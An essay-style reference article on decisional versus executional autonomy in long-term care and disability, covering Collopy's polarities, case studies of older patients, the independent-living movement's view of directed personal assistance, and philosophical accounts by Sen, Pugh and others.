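# Decisional and executional autonomy in relationships of assistance

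## What the distinction says and where it comes from

Decisional autonomy and executional autonomy are terms from the ethics of long-term care, which concerns people who need help over months or years because of age, illness or disability. Decisional autonomy means being able and free to make one's own decisions, and executional autonomy means being able and free to carry them out oneself. Most adults have both most of the time and have no reason to tell them apart. The difference starts to matter when someone can still decide but needs a helper (a nurse, a relative, a paid assistant, perhaps a machine) to carry out the decision.

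One such person is Mrs White, an 83-year-old widow who lives alone with two cats in a small apartment. The health care ethicist Lynn Maitland describes her case in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2012) and credits it to a 1995 book chapter by the theologian Bart Collopy. A year ago Mrs White fell on the sidewalk and broke her hip. Since then she has had 15 hours of help a week from a home care aide and a monthly visit from a nurse. Her apartment is full of old furniture, newspapers and her late husband's books. It has no air conditioning, and the neighbourhood has become unsafe. About once a week she goes to the grocery store at the end of the block. The rest of the time she sits, looks out of the window and pets the cats. The aide finds her pleasant but wants the "junk" gone, and worries that a nephew is taking her money. The nurse suggests more hours of help and mentions assisted living.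 Mrs White refuses both. She likes her privacy and intends to stay where she is for the rest of her life.

Nothing in this story suggests that Mrs White misunderstands her situation, but a worried nurse could easily read the refusal itself as a symptom. According to Maitland, doubts about a frail patient's ability to decide come up most often when the patient disagrees with what the professionals recommend. She quotes Collopy's warning, in a 1993 chapter on home care, that carers may take "physical frailty as cognitive frailty", odd habits as mental disturbance, and an occasional lapse as proof of permanent incapacity. Carers could make at least two of these mistakes about Mrs White, given her bad hip and her piles of newspapers.

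Hospitals can make the same mistake when they discharge patients quickly. Maitland describes discharges in which a physician who may never have seen the patient out of bed pronounces her unsafe to go home, therapists rely on her chart, and the family learns that it has two days to choose a facility. Until then, the staff had carefully asked her for her decisions about her treatment. The problem is not limited to old age. In *Personal Autonomy and Disability*, the Czech social scientist Lenka Krhutová cites a finding by the scholar Ells that professionals generally take a disabled person's need for help with bathing, dressing, cooking or shopping as proof that she is dependent or unable to make decisions about her own life.

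### Collopy's six polarities

Collopy had taken up this kind of confusion in 1988, in a supplement to the journal *The Gerontologist* for which Hofland (1988), in *Autonomy in long term care*, wrote the overview. His claim was that conflicts over autonomy in long-term care can begin with the concept itself, because people miss basic distinctions that the single word covers. He spoke of the concept's "conceptual plasticity", in a phrase that Krhutová repeats, and thought a final definition impossible. What he offered was six pairs of opposites, which he called polarities, with case studies to show how each pair leads to ethical trouble in practice. A detailed account of them appears in a doctoral thesis by the nursing researcher Claire Welford (2012), in *Exploring and Enhancing Autonomy for Older People in Residential Care*. With some help from later writers, the six come to this:

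- Decisional and executional: making decisions, as against carrying them out.
- Direct and delegated: deciding and acting for oneself, as against authorising someone else to do so.
- Competent and incapacitated: having the ability that an activity calls for, or lacking it.
- Authentic and inauthentic: choices that fit the person's values and life history, or choices that do not.
- Immediate and long-range: the person's autonomy at this moment, as against her autonomy in the future.
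- Negative and positive: roughly, being free to refuse, as against getting active support for what one wants.

The wording for the last pair is a compromise. Welford connects the positive side with professionals who speak up for what a resident has said she needs, and the negative side, in one place, with protecting her from harmful decisions. *Key professional stakeholders roles in promoting older people's autonomy in residential care* (Moilanen, Suhonen and Kangasniemi, 2024) describes positive autonomy as carrying out a decision and negative autonomy as declining or withdrawing from something. The time-related pair is easier to define. A person with dementia may have lucid spells in which she can make a particular decision, and carers who attend only to her long-term goals will miss them.

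Some later papers count differently. Van Loon, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *How older adults with physical impairments maintain their autonomy in nursing homes*, credit Collopy with five dimensions: delegated, decisional, executional, direct and authentic autonomy. The abstract of Collopy's paper lists six polarities, or twelve terms. The shorter list leaves out competence, time and the negative–positive pair, and it keeps "authentic" without its opposite. Both lists include decisional and executional autonomy.

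### Being able and being free

Short definitions of decisional and executional autonomy differ in what they imply can stop a person from acting on a decision. Cardol, de Jong and Ward (2002), in *On autonomy and participation in rehabilitation*, define decisional autonomy as the ability to make decisions without external restraint, and executional autonomy as the ability to act as one wishes. The psychiatric paper *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* calls Collopy's second realm "physical autonomy", which suggests that the only obstacle is the body. In her table, Welford instead explains executional autonomy through a person whom other people prevent from implementing her decisions.

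The definition needs the words "able and free" because either inability or restriction can prevent a person from carrying out a task. A man whose hands shake too much for him to shave lacks executional autonomy over shaving and needs a helper. A man whose nursing home locks the razors away also lacks it, but he needs access to the razors.

Maitland's second case shows how the two obstacles can mix. Mrs Moran, 88, has congestive heart failure and lives up a flight of stairs. After she spends a week in hospital, her therapists think she can manage at home but worry about the stairs, and her six children worry more. One son offers to buy her a condominium in the elevator building across the street. She refuses, but eventually agrees, reluctantly, to wear an alarm button and to go downstairs only when one of the children is there. She is as physically able after the family meeting as before it,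 but she has decided to give up some executional autonomy. One may wonder how freely she decided this with her worried children around her.

### Four combinations

A person can have either kind of autonomy without the other. In a typology that Krhutová reports, the French writers Pichaud and Thareau sort people into four types by whether they are autonomous, which they define as being able to lead life by one's own rules, and whether they are self-sufficient in the activities of daily living.

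A person can be both autonomous and self-sufficient, as Mrs White was before her fall, when her only ailments were minor arthritis and high blood pressure. A person can also be autonomous without being self-sufficient, and Krhutová gives the example of Jana Hrdá, a 61-year-old expert on social services who is quadriplegic. Hrdá calls her physical dependence on others "complete, daily, and permanent", but she also calls herself autonomous. She weighs information, decides, and takes responsibility for the result. She also trains social services assistants, and she stresses that the tool of her autonomy is what an assistant does, not the assistant as a person.

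The reverse combination is less familiar. Pichaud and Thareau describe people who meet their own needs but under the supervision of others. An example would be a man who washes, dresses and eats without help, while his daughter decides where he lives, what he spends and when he may go out. Finally, some people are neither autonomous nor self-sufficient, such as someone in late dementia who can no longer wash and no longer knows that he needs to.

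The typology does not match Collopy's pair exactly. Self-sufficiency covers only the "able" half of executional autonomy, so the man without his razors would still count as self-sufficient. Pichaud and Thareau also use the word "autonomous" only for deciding, and so take a position on whether carrying things out belongs to autonomy. The four types still show that nobody can infer one ability from the other. Hrdá needs help with everything physical, but it would be wrong to conclude that she needs someone to decide for her.

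Decisional and executional autonomy can vary separately and still affect each other. In *Autonomies in Interaction*, the philosopher Ion Arrieta Valero (2019) divides patient autonomy into five dimensions (decisional, executive, functional, informative and narrative). He holds that a patient may fail in one while remaining fully autonomous in others, but that serious damage to one tends to affect the rest. His main example is psoriasis, a chronic skin disease for which many patients agree to a treatment with creams and then do not keep it up. In Spain, about 85% of patients with mild to moderate psoriasis do not follow their treatment properly. By "executive" autonomy he means planning, sequencing and performing the tasks of managing an illness. This is broader than Collopy's term in one way, since a patient who is physically able to do the tasks can still fail at it.

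Losing physical abilities can also lead to a loss of decisional autonomy because of how other people respond. Krhutová, citing the sociologist Dana Sýkorová, writes that when those around a disabled person expect her to be incapable of deciding, she becomes less autonomous and behaves more dependently, and they become more protective. If that is right, people who make the error Collopy warned about can cause some of the incapacity they assume.

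### What the distinction is not

People most readily confuse decisional autonomy with decisional capacity, the mental ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision. Capacity is necessary for decisional autonomy but does not guarantee it. The hospital patient whose family has two days to find her a facility may have all the capacity she ever had but no say in the decision. Collopy, in the 1995 chapter that Maitland uses, described capacity as varied and shifting in many elderly people, present in some areas of choice and absent in others. Someone who can no longer manage her investments may still be able to decide when to go to bed. Executional autonomy is separate from capacity, since a broken hip does not affect whether a person can understand and weigh a choice.

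A second confusion is between autonomy and independence. A scoping review of rehabilitation by Mazer, Hunt and their co-authors found that the field uses "autonomy" both in the decisional sense and for functional independence, so a therapist who reports a loss of autonomy may mean only that the patient cannot climb stairs. *Living with Uncertainty*, a Swedish study of older people's decisions, distinguishes self-determination, which is deciding in accordance with one's own will, from independence, which concerns how one carries out the decision.

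In popular use, independence also means simply staying out of a nursing home. Collopy thought this too narrow, because it ties independence to where a person lives and ignores the many choices that make up a day. Boyle (2004) offers some support for his view in *Facilitating choice and control for older people in long-term care*, which found that older people in institutions felt they had more decisional autonomy in everyday life than older people who received care at home. The finding concerns people's perceptions of their own situation and is little guide to any particular home or institution, but it does undermine the assumption that people who stay in their own homes keep control. Even if Mrs White won the argument about assisted living, that would not settle who decides about the newspapers, the cats or the time of her bath.

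Delegation is the third and most troublesome source of confusion. A person exercises delegated autonomy by choosing to hand decisions or tasks to someone else, which Moilanen and colleagues describe as freely authorising others. Welford's table, by contrast, assigns it to people who lack the capacity to make an autonomous decision. On that wording, delegation would be a symptom of incapacity, whereas on the first reading it requires capacity. The reading of Moilanen and colleagues is more useful because it fits the ordinary meaning of the word and keeps delegation distinct from "incapacitated", which is a separate entry on Collopy's list.

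In this sense, a person can delegate either a decision or the task of carrying it out. A healthy man who pays a gardener has delegated a task he could do himself. A patient who tells her doctor to choose the treatment has delegated a decision, though she may well need no physical help. A woman who cannot lift her arms and tells an assistant which shirt to fetch and how to put it on her has delegated the task but kept the decision. If the home sends an assistant who dresses her without asking, she has delegated nothing, although the assistant's movements may look exactly the same.

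Van Loon and colleagues shadowed 17 residents of two Dutch nursing-home units and saw the contrast in two people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. One made her wishes clear without words and could carry out decisions herself. The other left matters to her husband, who spent most of the day with her.

Some people hand over decisions because they would rather not make them. Funk (2002), in *Autonomy, in Context*, interviewed 100 mentally able residents of six care facilities in Victoria, British Columbia, about bedtimes, medication, room transfers and advance directives (instructions for future medical care). A large proportion wanted full, independent involvement. But the earlier research she reviewed had almost always found a minority who did not, and in one study 38% of residents preferred not to take part in decisions about resuscitation. Drawing on Collopy's paper, Funk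 points out that if staff encourage a reluctant resident to make a choice, it may not be authentically hers. Respecting decisional autonomy therefore has to include respecting a person's decision to let someone else decide.

### The question it leaves open

Collopy's terms count both making decisions and carrying them out as autonomy, but this doesn't settle whether a person who loses executional autonomy has lost any autonomy. Philosophers differ on whether autonomy includes carrying out decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* treats autonomy as generally distinct from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some accounts, with enough resources and power to make one's desires effective. On that usage, Mrs White's hip would have reduced her freedom but not her autonomy. Other definitions include execution.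 The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, reports that in much recent writing an autonomous person is someone able and free to act as "primary judge and executor" of her own life. Racine, Kusch and colleagues (2021), in *Making autonomy an instrument*, include enactment among the abilities that make up autonomy.

There are three main answers. The independent-living movement, in which disabled people define independence as control over one's life rather than doing things unaided, holds that a person who directs a helper has lost no autonomy. A second view counts doing things oneself as part of autonomy, so a person lacks some autonomy even if a helper follows every instruction perfectly. A third view holds that deciding and doing are a single activity shared by the person and the helper, so they can't be compared as two separate things. One reason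 for thinking so is the philosopher George Agich's observation that most everyday choices are habits, which nobody experiences as explicit decisions.

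## The view that deciding is enough

The claim that a person who directs a helper loses no autonomy came out of a practical fight over who controls the help. The first Centre for Independent Living opened in Berkeley, California, in 1972. One of its main concerns, according to Mladenov's *Personal Assistance* (2023), was helping disabled people hire and manage their own assistants. In Britain, some residents of care homes had been asking since the 1960s to live in the community with paid support. Bracking and Cowan (1998) recount in *It's MY life*, a guide for disabled people in Gateshead, that the founders of a centre in Hampshire won control of the money their local authority had been paying to keep them in residential care. After moving out, they still needed help with washing and dressing, but they could choose who helped and tell that person what to do.

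### Independence as control

Activists called what these people had gained "independence", although most people use the word to mean managing without help. The blogger thesteveway needs another person to get him up, showered and dressed. He writes of the usual meaning in *What "Independence" Actually Means When You Can't Get Out of Bed Alone*: "By that definition, I've never been independent a single day of my life."

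Simon Brisenden, a British pioneer of independent living, defined independence differently in his "Charter for Personal Care", which Bracking and Cowan quote. He wrote that independent people "have control over their lives" and need not do every task themselves. In his view, a person becomes independent by getting help when and how she needs it, whatever she can do unaided. The disability scholar Colin Barnes made a similar point in a 1996 article on the "myth of the independent researcher". In the passage that Krhutová quotes, he observes that nobody, disabled or not, can do everything alone. For Barnes, independent people are those who take control of their lives and "choose what kind of life they are going to lead".

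This definition has since reached international law. Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which came into force in 2008, recognises disabled people's equal right to live independently. *General comment No. 5* (2017), by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, is the official guide to what that right means. The committee describes independent living as "the freedom to choose and control" and warns against taking it "solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself". Its examples range from where and with whom a person lives to whether she sleeps in, keeps pets or has candles on the table.

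Many professionals still use the older meaning. Krhutová cites Reindal, who found in 1999 that professionals tend to define a disabled person's independence by personal care activities, while disabled people tend to define it by control over their lives. Think Local Act Personal's *Independence* points out that people in British social care use the word both ways. An official who promises to keep someone independent may therefore mean that she should get by without support.

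### The argument in steps

Brisenden, Barnes and the committee were defining independence, but their definitions also supply an argument about autonomy:

1. Autonomy is control over what happens in one's life.
2. To have that control, one needs one's decisions to take effect. One does not need to carry them out with one's own muscles.
3. Help that a person directs makes her decisions take effect.
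4. So directed help leaves her autonomy whole.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, that autonomy is control over what happens. Anyone who accepts this will find the rest hard to resist, since the dishes end up equally clean whoever washes them. But someone who thinks that carrying out a decision is itself a kind of autonomy, as Collopy's terms suggest, will reject that premise.

Barnes's reason for the premise is that nobody does everything alone. This is a good reason not to define independence as doing everything oneself, since nobody would then be independent. But it does not rule out the milder view that doing some things oneself matters to some degree. The committee's word "solely" also leaves room for that view, and in the same paragraph the committee writes that people's "actions and decisions" make them who they are.

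The premise about muscles has better support, from a comparison with non-disabled people and from the economist Amartya Sen's work on freedom. The premise about directed help is partly a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on how people organise the help.

### Everyone relies on other people's work

Adolf Ratzka, who directed the Independent Living Institute in Sweden, needed personal assistants himself and wrote some of the movement's best-known texts. In *Towards an operational definition of Personal Assistance* (1992), he starts from the fact that everybody uses assistance. People take their cars to a mechanic because they lack the knowledge or the time to repair them. A factory owner who tried to do all the work himself would soon be exhausted or out of business. Nobody thinks car owners and factory owners should be ashamed of this, and Ratzka asks why disabled people should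 hesitate to do the same. A man who has an assistant cook his dinner delegates the task so that he can spend his time and energy on something he does better.

This is an argument from parity, based on the principle that like cases should be judged alike. An airline passenger is an even clearer example than Ratzka's car owner. She cannot fly the plane and depends on the crew for her life for several hours, but nobody calls her less autonomous than the pilot. Anyone who says that a woman loses autonomy by needing an assistant to dress her has to explain why the passenger doesn't lose any. If the passenger wants to be on another continent tomorrow, she can't get there without a crew, so the explanation can't be that she has a choice and the disabled woman has none.

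Ratzka also thinks that doing everything oneself can leave a person with less control. He calls this "false independence" and blames rehabilitation professionals who urge disabled people to push their limits, use the manual wheelchair and treat assistance as a last resort. Some people who follow this advice spend the whole morning getting up, washed and dressed, and are then so tired that they rest all afternoon to be able to get themselves back to bed. Many have no job and no time for politics, but they are proud of being independent. Ratzka adds that they may be wearing out their remaining muscles and nerves, and complains that rehabilitation professionals do not teach people how to delegate.

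His example is strong evidence that help can give people more control over their lives, but weaker evidence that they give up nothing by accepting it. If an assistant gets a woman dressed in twenty minutes and she then goes to work, she has gained far more control over her day than she has given up, though she may still have given up a little.

### Sen on who holds the controls

Sen's distinction bears on whether a person must act herself to have control. In a 1983 paper, which Pettit discusses in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Sen considered what it means for a person to be decisive over whether A or B happens. On a narrow reading, her own act of choosing must settle it. On a broader reading, which Sen preferred, the result need only depend on what she would have chosen. His example is an unconscious patient who had wanted to avoid a certain treatment. The doctors respect this wish, although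 they think doing so reduces the chances of recovery. The patient does nothing, but Sen holds that the doctors have served the patient's liberty. He concluded that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

Sen uses "control" only for direct control, in which the person does the choosing. Brisenden uses the word more broadly, so the two do not disagree. Someone who directs an assistant is in a stronger position than Sen's patient. A man who cannot lift a spoon but asks for soup instead of fish has made the choice himself, and his choice determines what he eats. If the patient keeps her liberty without choosing or acting, it is hard to see why the man should lose his merely because someone else feeds him.

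Pettit adds that to be free, a person must get what she wants because she wants it, and must be able to get the alternative if she wants that instead. *Self-determination for Persons with Extensive Disabilities through Direct Payments for Personal Assistance* (Ratzka 2017) gives an example. In the institution where Ratzka lived as a young man, he had to go to bed at 8 p.m. because that was the only time enough staff were on duty to put everyone to bed. A resident who liked going to bed early would have got what he wanted, but not because he wanted it. With a personal assistant, he could have gone to bed at 8 one night and at midnight the next.

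A person can decide what her assistants do without giving orders all day. According to Pettit, people can act under the control of someone's preference by following what she says now or what she told them earlier, or by guessing what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. An assistant who makes the usual breakfast without asking can therefore still be carrying out the person's decision. He is following a standing instruction, a decision made once that governs many later acts of help.

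Sen's work also supports the premise that directed help makes decisions take effect. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he contrasts negative freedom, the absence of certain restraints by other people, with positive freedom, which concerns what a person can actually choose to do or achieve. An unemployed man may go hungry although nobody has stopped him from looking for work. Bracking and Cowan describe a similar case, in which someone cannot get out of bed because no suitable help is available. Nobody is restraining her, but when an assistant arrives she becomes able to get up if she chooses, so on the positive account she has gained freedom.

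Using Sen this way raises two difficulties. First, he was writing about liberty, and his distinction carries over to autonomy only if autonomy is also a matter of what happens. Second, he asks for less than the independent-living movement does. A nurse who read a patient's wishes perfectly and acted on them without ever consulting her could satisfy Sen's broad reading. Ratzka would object. He complains of professionals and politicians who assume that people with extensive disabilities have only simple needs, which others can easily interpret and anticipate. He complains partly because they guess wrong, but he also wants disabled people to make the decisions, and the nurse would leave her patient no decisions to make.

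### What the person has to direct

The claim covers directed help only, so a lot depends on what counts as directing. Ratzka's test in his 1992 text is whether "the user is the boss", which he breaks down into five matters for the person to decide. A comparison of personal assistance with ordinary home care by Mladenov, Elder-Woodward and colleagues (2022) shows what each involves in practice:

- **Who helps.** The person recruits her assistants and can dismiss them. If one is ill, only she may choose a substitute, whereas a home care agency sends whichever worker it has to hand.
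- **With what.** The tasks include anything she would do herself if she were not disabled, such as driving, gardening or the physical side of looking after a small child. Home care mostly means washing, dressing, cleaning and cooking.
- **When.** She may use four hours of help one day and eight the next. Home care workers come at fixed hours.
- **Where.** The assistant goes where she goes, including to work and on holiday. If help is available only in a particular building, she has to follow the help.
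- **How.** She trains the assistant and gives the instructions. In home care, an agency may consider her preferences, but the final decision belongs to whoever commissions or provides the service.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that a disabled person should control the funding for her assistance and should not have to share an assistant without her full and free consent. It also says that she can choose how much control to exercise and can contract out an employer's duties, as long as decisions about the assistance remain centred on her. This is delegated autonomy, and she still directs her help when someone else runs the payroll.

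These conditions exclude a lot of existing help, including much of what people receive at home. Ratzka calls some community services "mobile, ambulatory institutions" because a supervisor still hires the workers and sets their hours. Mrs White's help, 15 hours a week from an aide who wants to clear out her belongings, probably would not meet the conditions. Nor would she have qualified for Sweden's personal assistance payments, which about 16,000 people were receiving in 2017. Under the rules Ratzka described that year, the law excluded anyone who became disabled after 65.

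An airline passenger would also fail Ratzka's test. She chooses the airline and the flight, but she can't tell the pilot how to fly or send him away if she dislikes him. If she is still fully autonomous, the test may seem too demanding. The most likely explanation is that the pilot's choices affect very little of what she cares about, as long as she arrives. An assistant's choices about how to dress or feed someone affect much more of what that person cares about, and how the person looks when leaving the house may be the very thing they were deciding.

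### Help that is intimate, constant and hard to replace

The parity argument is strongest for help that is impersonal and occasional and comes from people who are easy to replace. The help that Ratzka and Hrdá need is often personal and frequent, and comes from people who are hard to replace. Krhutová writes that people who can meet their needs with their own bodies do not have to live at the mercy of others' time, moods and goodwill. Car owners are also subject to a mechanic's moods, but only while the car is being repaired.

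The choice of helper matters more when the help is intimate. In his institution, Ratzka had to accept help with the most intimate things even from people he did not get along with. This is not a counterexample to the claim about directed help, because he was not directing it. But even a woman who chooses all her assistants can decide only who sees her in the bath, not whether anyone does, an option most adults take for granted. By Pettit's test, her preference is decisive between one assistant and another but not between having an assistant there and being alone. One could call this a loss of privacy rather than autonomy. Comparing her with an airline passenger will not settle the matter, because the passenger has not given up anything similar.

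Timing becomes a problem when a person needs constant help. A driver sees her mechanic a few times a year, but a person who needs help with nearly everything has to fit nearly everything around a helper's working hours. Ratzka describes how Stockholm's municipal home helpers went from one client to the next, so that a delay early in the day left less time for everyone after it. More hours would solve much of this. About 16% of the people receiving the Swedish payments were working, and he reports that another 24% could have worked with more hours of assistance. A person who always has an assistant at hand can act on a whim almost as quickly as anyone else, but she is hardly ever alone.

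Ratzka's answer to the problem of replacement is a market, in which people who don't like Company A can take their money to Company B. In 2017 Sweden had nearly a thousand organisations offering personal assistance. Mladenov warns that where funding is too low, people may have trouble finding assistants and fall back on relatives, who are presumably the hardest helpers to dismiss. Even in a good market it takes time to find someone new, and a man who needs to go to the toilet can't wait while he interviews candidates. This gives the helper power, and it also means that some of the man's decisions won't take effect when he needs them to.

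Parity therefore shows that needing other people's work does not in itself make anyone less autonomous. A person who needs that work all day, and on her own body, may still have less autonomy than her neighbours. That depends on money, hours and the supply of assistants, and perhaps also on how much it matters to be able to do without them. Ratzka could accept most of this, because he presents "the same choices and control" as something disabled people demand and says that very few of them have it.

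### Full autonomy or enough of it

Having enough autonomy is different from having full autonomy. A person has enough if she runs her own life and other people have no grounds for deciding in her place. She has full autonomy, in the sense the argument's conclusion requires, if directing a helper leaves her with no less autonomy than she would have if she did the same things herself. The woman who can never bathe alone might have plenty of autonomy by any reasonable standard and still have slightly less than she would without her disability.

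To show that people who need help can be independent, Barnes and Brisenden need only the weaker claim that independence does not require doing every task oneself. The UN committee asks that disabled people have "the same degree of choice and control" as other members of the community, and they could have this equality even if nobody's autonomy were complete. The committee uses the word "full" to set a standard for services, saying that personal assistance without "full self-determination and self-control" fails to comply with Article 19. This leaves open whether someone whose services meet the standard has lost anything.

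Ratzka comes closest to needing the stronger claim. He writes in his 2017 essay that personal assistance aims to let people live as they would without their disability, and he judges a service's quality by how far it achieves this. He is comparing a person with herself, so anything she can no longer choose counts as a shortfall, even if her neighbours cannot choose it either. But he adds "as much as possible", which seems to allow some of the shortfall to remain.

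Jana Hrdá, a quadriplegic social-services expert, expresses this view in terms of her own life. Her idea of autonomy includes nothing that requires the use of her hands. She treats her dependence as an objective fact about her disability and accepts help as a matter of course.

Hrdá says that the tool of her autonomy is what the assistant does, not the assistant. This answers a worry that Ratzka's language of bosses can make the helper sound like a piece of equipment. Hrdá calls her assistant a full and unique human being, and she trains assistants to work in a way that is acceptable to them as well as to her, because she thinks this is a matter of autonomy too. Her remark fits less well with the first item on Ratzka's list. If only the act mattered, any assistant who performed it equally well would do, but Ratzka's years in the institution suggest that it matters a great deal who does the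 washing.

Krhutová cautions that nobody can generalise from Hrdá's views, and one person's account of herself cannot prove that directed help does not reduce autonomy. Hrdá makes the weaker claim that she is autonomous, without comparing herself to how she would be if she could move.

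## The view that doing things oneself is part of autonomy

Hrdá leaves out the comparison that matters most to the second view. Suppose a woman has all the hours of assistance she wants, from an assistant who follows every instruction perfectly. Then she recovers the use of her arms and starts doing the same things herself. Her decisions and their results are the same as before, but on the second view she now has more autonomy. Some definitions guarantee this answer. Moilanen and colleagues, for example, count "autonomy of execution" as part of autonomy, alongside control over decisions. But defining autonomy this way can't show that the woman was missing anything while her assistant did the work.

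### Pugh's practical dimension

In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh (2020) divides autonomy into a decisional dimension, which is whether a person makes her own decisions, and a practical dimension, which is whether she is able to act on them. Other people can take away her practical autonomy by stopping her. She can also lack it because of a disease or disability, or because she doesn't have an ability her goal requires.

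Other philosophers disagree. John Christman, whom Pugh quotes, says that often failing to complete his plans makes him less free but no less autonomous. Pugh agrees that autonomy can't require success. He requires only that a person be able to act effectively. When an ability comes in degrees, he tests for it by asking what happens in "nearby possible worlds", meaning ways things could easily have gone. Suppose a man with unsteady hands tries to thread a needle and fails. If he could easily have managed it with the same hands, he was unlucky, and his practical autonomy is intact. If he would have failed however things had gone, he is unable to achieve his goal because of his hands.

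One of Pugh's three arguments for including the practical dimension in autonomy is based on how people use the word. It makes sense to say that a ban on euthanasia undermines the autonomy of terminally ill patients who want to end their suffering, even though the ban does not stop them from making decisions. Another argument is that deciding for oneself would be worth little to someone whose attempts to act always failed.

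Pugh thinks the strongest argument may be that people decide based on what they believe they can do, so limits on action also affect decisions. In one of his examples, Harry is looking after Jane's dog and wants to go to the pub. He hears Jane lock him in, resigns himself to staying, and convinces himself that he preferred to stay all along. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation, which means unconsciously changing what one wants to fit the available options. Pugh thinks it undermines autonomy, but that knowingly taking one's limits into account, as people do when they choose a career, does not. A resident of Ratzka's institution who talked himself into liking an 8 p.m. bedtime would be another example of adaptive preference formation.

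These are good reasons to care whether a person's decisions take effect, but they don't show that she must carry them out herself. In the euthanasia example, the patient wants something a doctor would do. Pugh allows for this by saying in a parenthesis that the person "or an authorized proxy" must be able to act effectively, though he then omits the qualification for brevity. If an assistant puts the resident to bed at midnight because he asked, the resident has practical autonomy over his bedtime.

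Pugh's view is therefore more useful to the independent-living movement than his emphasis on action suggests. It gives the movement a reason to say that someone left in bed because no assistant is available has lost autonomy as well as comfort. Christman would not accept this, but the movement's argument already depends on the idea that autonomy requires a person's decisions to take effect.

### Enactment as one ability among six

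Racine and colleagues write in the tradition of American pragmatism, which looks for the meaning of a concept in its practical implications. They treat autonomy as an ability made up of six others: voluntariness, self-control, information, deliberation, authenticity and enactment. They use "enactment" to mean that an autonomous decision leads to action, and they add that the person is frustrated when something hampers enactment. An action that shows all six abilities is an ideal, and most real actions fall somewhat short of it.

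This suits the second view because it makes autonomy a matter of degree. A woman who cannot act on her own decisions could be autonomous in five respects and deficient in the sixth. Someone who holds the view can then say that she has lost some autonomy and still accept that she runs her own life.

One reply open to defenders of directed help draws on Racine and colleagues, who do not rank the six abilities and say that when a person can't exercise one of them in some situation, the others take precedence. Their example is a choice about which no information exists. But this reply only explains why the woman still counts as autonomous. Someone who has to choose without information may choose autonomously but would still have been better off with it.

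The other, better reply is that their definition requires the decision to lead to action but does not specify whose action. When Hrdá asks her assistant to open a window and he opens it, her decision has led to action. She also has no reason to feel the frustration they associate with hampered enactment.

### Deciding well and not following through

Doctors have a more practical reason to look beyond decisions. Naik and colleagues argued in 2009 that patient autonomy has two components, decisional and executive, and that clinicians were assessing only the first. A patient with several chronic illnesses may have to take different drugs at different times, watch for changes and alter her habits. She can understand the plan, sincerely agree to it and still fail to carry it out at home. *Autonomy and Chronic Illness*, a commentary on their paper, describes such patients as having autonomy of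 thought and of will but not of action.

The patient may not report the failure, or even notice it. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* cites a study in which older people who neglected themselves said they were taking their medication as prescribed, but researchers' counts of the pills left in the bottles did not match their reports. The paper recommends that clinicians ask such patients to state a decision and then demonstrate it.

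Physical limits can cause this kind of failure, and Naik and colleagues include functional barriers among its causes. MSD Manuals' *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, a reference text for doctors, also advises assessing whether a patient can carry out a decision, using a patient with a broken leg as an example. But another person can do the physical tasks that a broken leg prevents. The harder problem for such a patient is organising what needs to be done and making sure it continues.

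Arrieta Valero, who builds on the work of Naik and colleagues, separates these two problems. Getting dressed without help takes what he calls functional autonomy, while keeping to a decision to give up smoking takes executive autonomy. A man who can open his pill bottles may still lack executive autonomy because he forgets to take the pills. A woman who can't lift a pill to her mouth exercises executive autonomy when she arranges for an assistant to give it to her every morning, notices that it makes her dizzy, and asks the doctor for a different one.

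*The importance of executive deficits* (2002), on whether older patients can safely remain at home, treats directing help in the same way. It describes the warning sign as an inability to manage one's personal care "or to direct others to do so".

*Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* describes a patient, Mr. A, who could do neither. He was 74 and lived alone in squalor, with cartons of rusting cans of spoiled food stacked in his driveway. He kept failing to take his medication. He scored 28 out of 30 on a standard short test of mental functioning, and a psychiatric consultant had not found him incapacitated during an earlier admission. A later scan showed damage to one frontal lobe. On the ward he never started an activity, but he joined in once someone else had. He strongly objected to going into a nursing home but suggested no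 alternative.

Like Mrs White, Mr. A lived among his clutter and refused to move. But she planned to stay there with her aide and her monthly nurse, whereas he had no plan, and an assistant who waited for his instructions might not have received any. He also had delusions, though these cleared up with medication, so his case is not a pure example of good decisions badly carried out. The paper treats the ability to make and carry out plans as part of decisional autonomy, and concludes that someone else had to decide for him.

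Besides making a good decision, then, a patient needs to plan, monitor how things are going and arrange help. People who can't move their arms or legs can do all of this, so the two-component account partly supports the first view. It also shows how much people have to do under the first view. Some people who know what they want would be bad at being Ratzka's "boss". Even if they contracted out much of the work, they would still have to notice when the help was going wrong.

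A helper can sometimes also help a person follow through on a decision. Pugh discusses Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to release him, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards the rocks. Similarly, a man trying to give up smoking could tell his assistant to ignore any request for cigarettes. By following this standing instruction, the assistant helps him keep to his decision. This works only if the decision was his to begin with. *Clinical and Ethical Implications* warns that some patients with impaired executive functions respond so readily to cues that a clinician can get them to "accept" a plan just by prompting them.

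### Acts that nobody can do for someone else

The case for the second view is stronger when a helper's action cannot stand in for the person's own. If a father wants to comfort his daughter after a nightmare but sends his assistant instead, the daughter may calm down, but he hasn't comforted her. A woman who has hurt her sister can't get someone else to be sorry in her place. A cellist who wants to play would not be satisfied by hearing cello music on the radio.

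Whether a helper can achieve a person's goal for her depends on whether she wants something done or wants to do it herself. If she just wants clean dishes, a helper can wash them for her. But if she wants to wash them herself, even a perfect helper cannot achieve that for her, and neither can Pugh's authorised proxy.

Pugh also discusses Tom Pinch, an imaginary man who is free to do everything except the one thing he really wants. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who devised the example, thought that Pinch lacks only contentment, but Pugh replies that he lacks practical autonomy. A paralysed cellist with excellent assistants is in much the same position if playing is what she wants most. Defining autonomy as control over what happens in her life doesn't avoid the problem, because whether she plays tonight is part of what happens in her life, and she can't control it.

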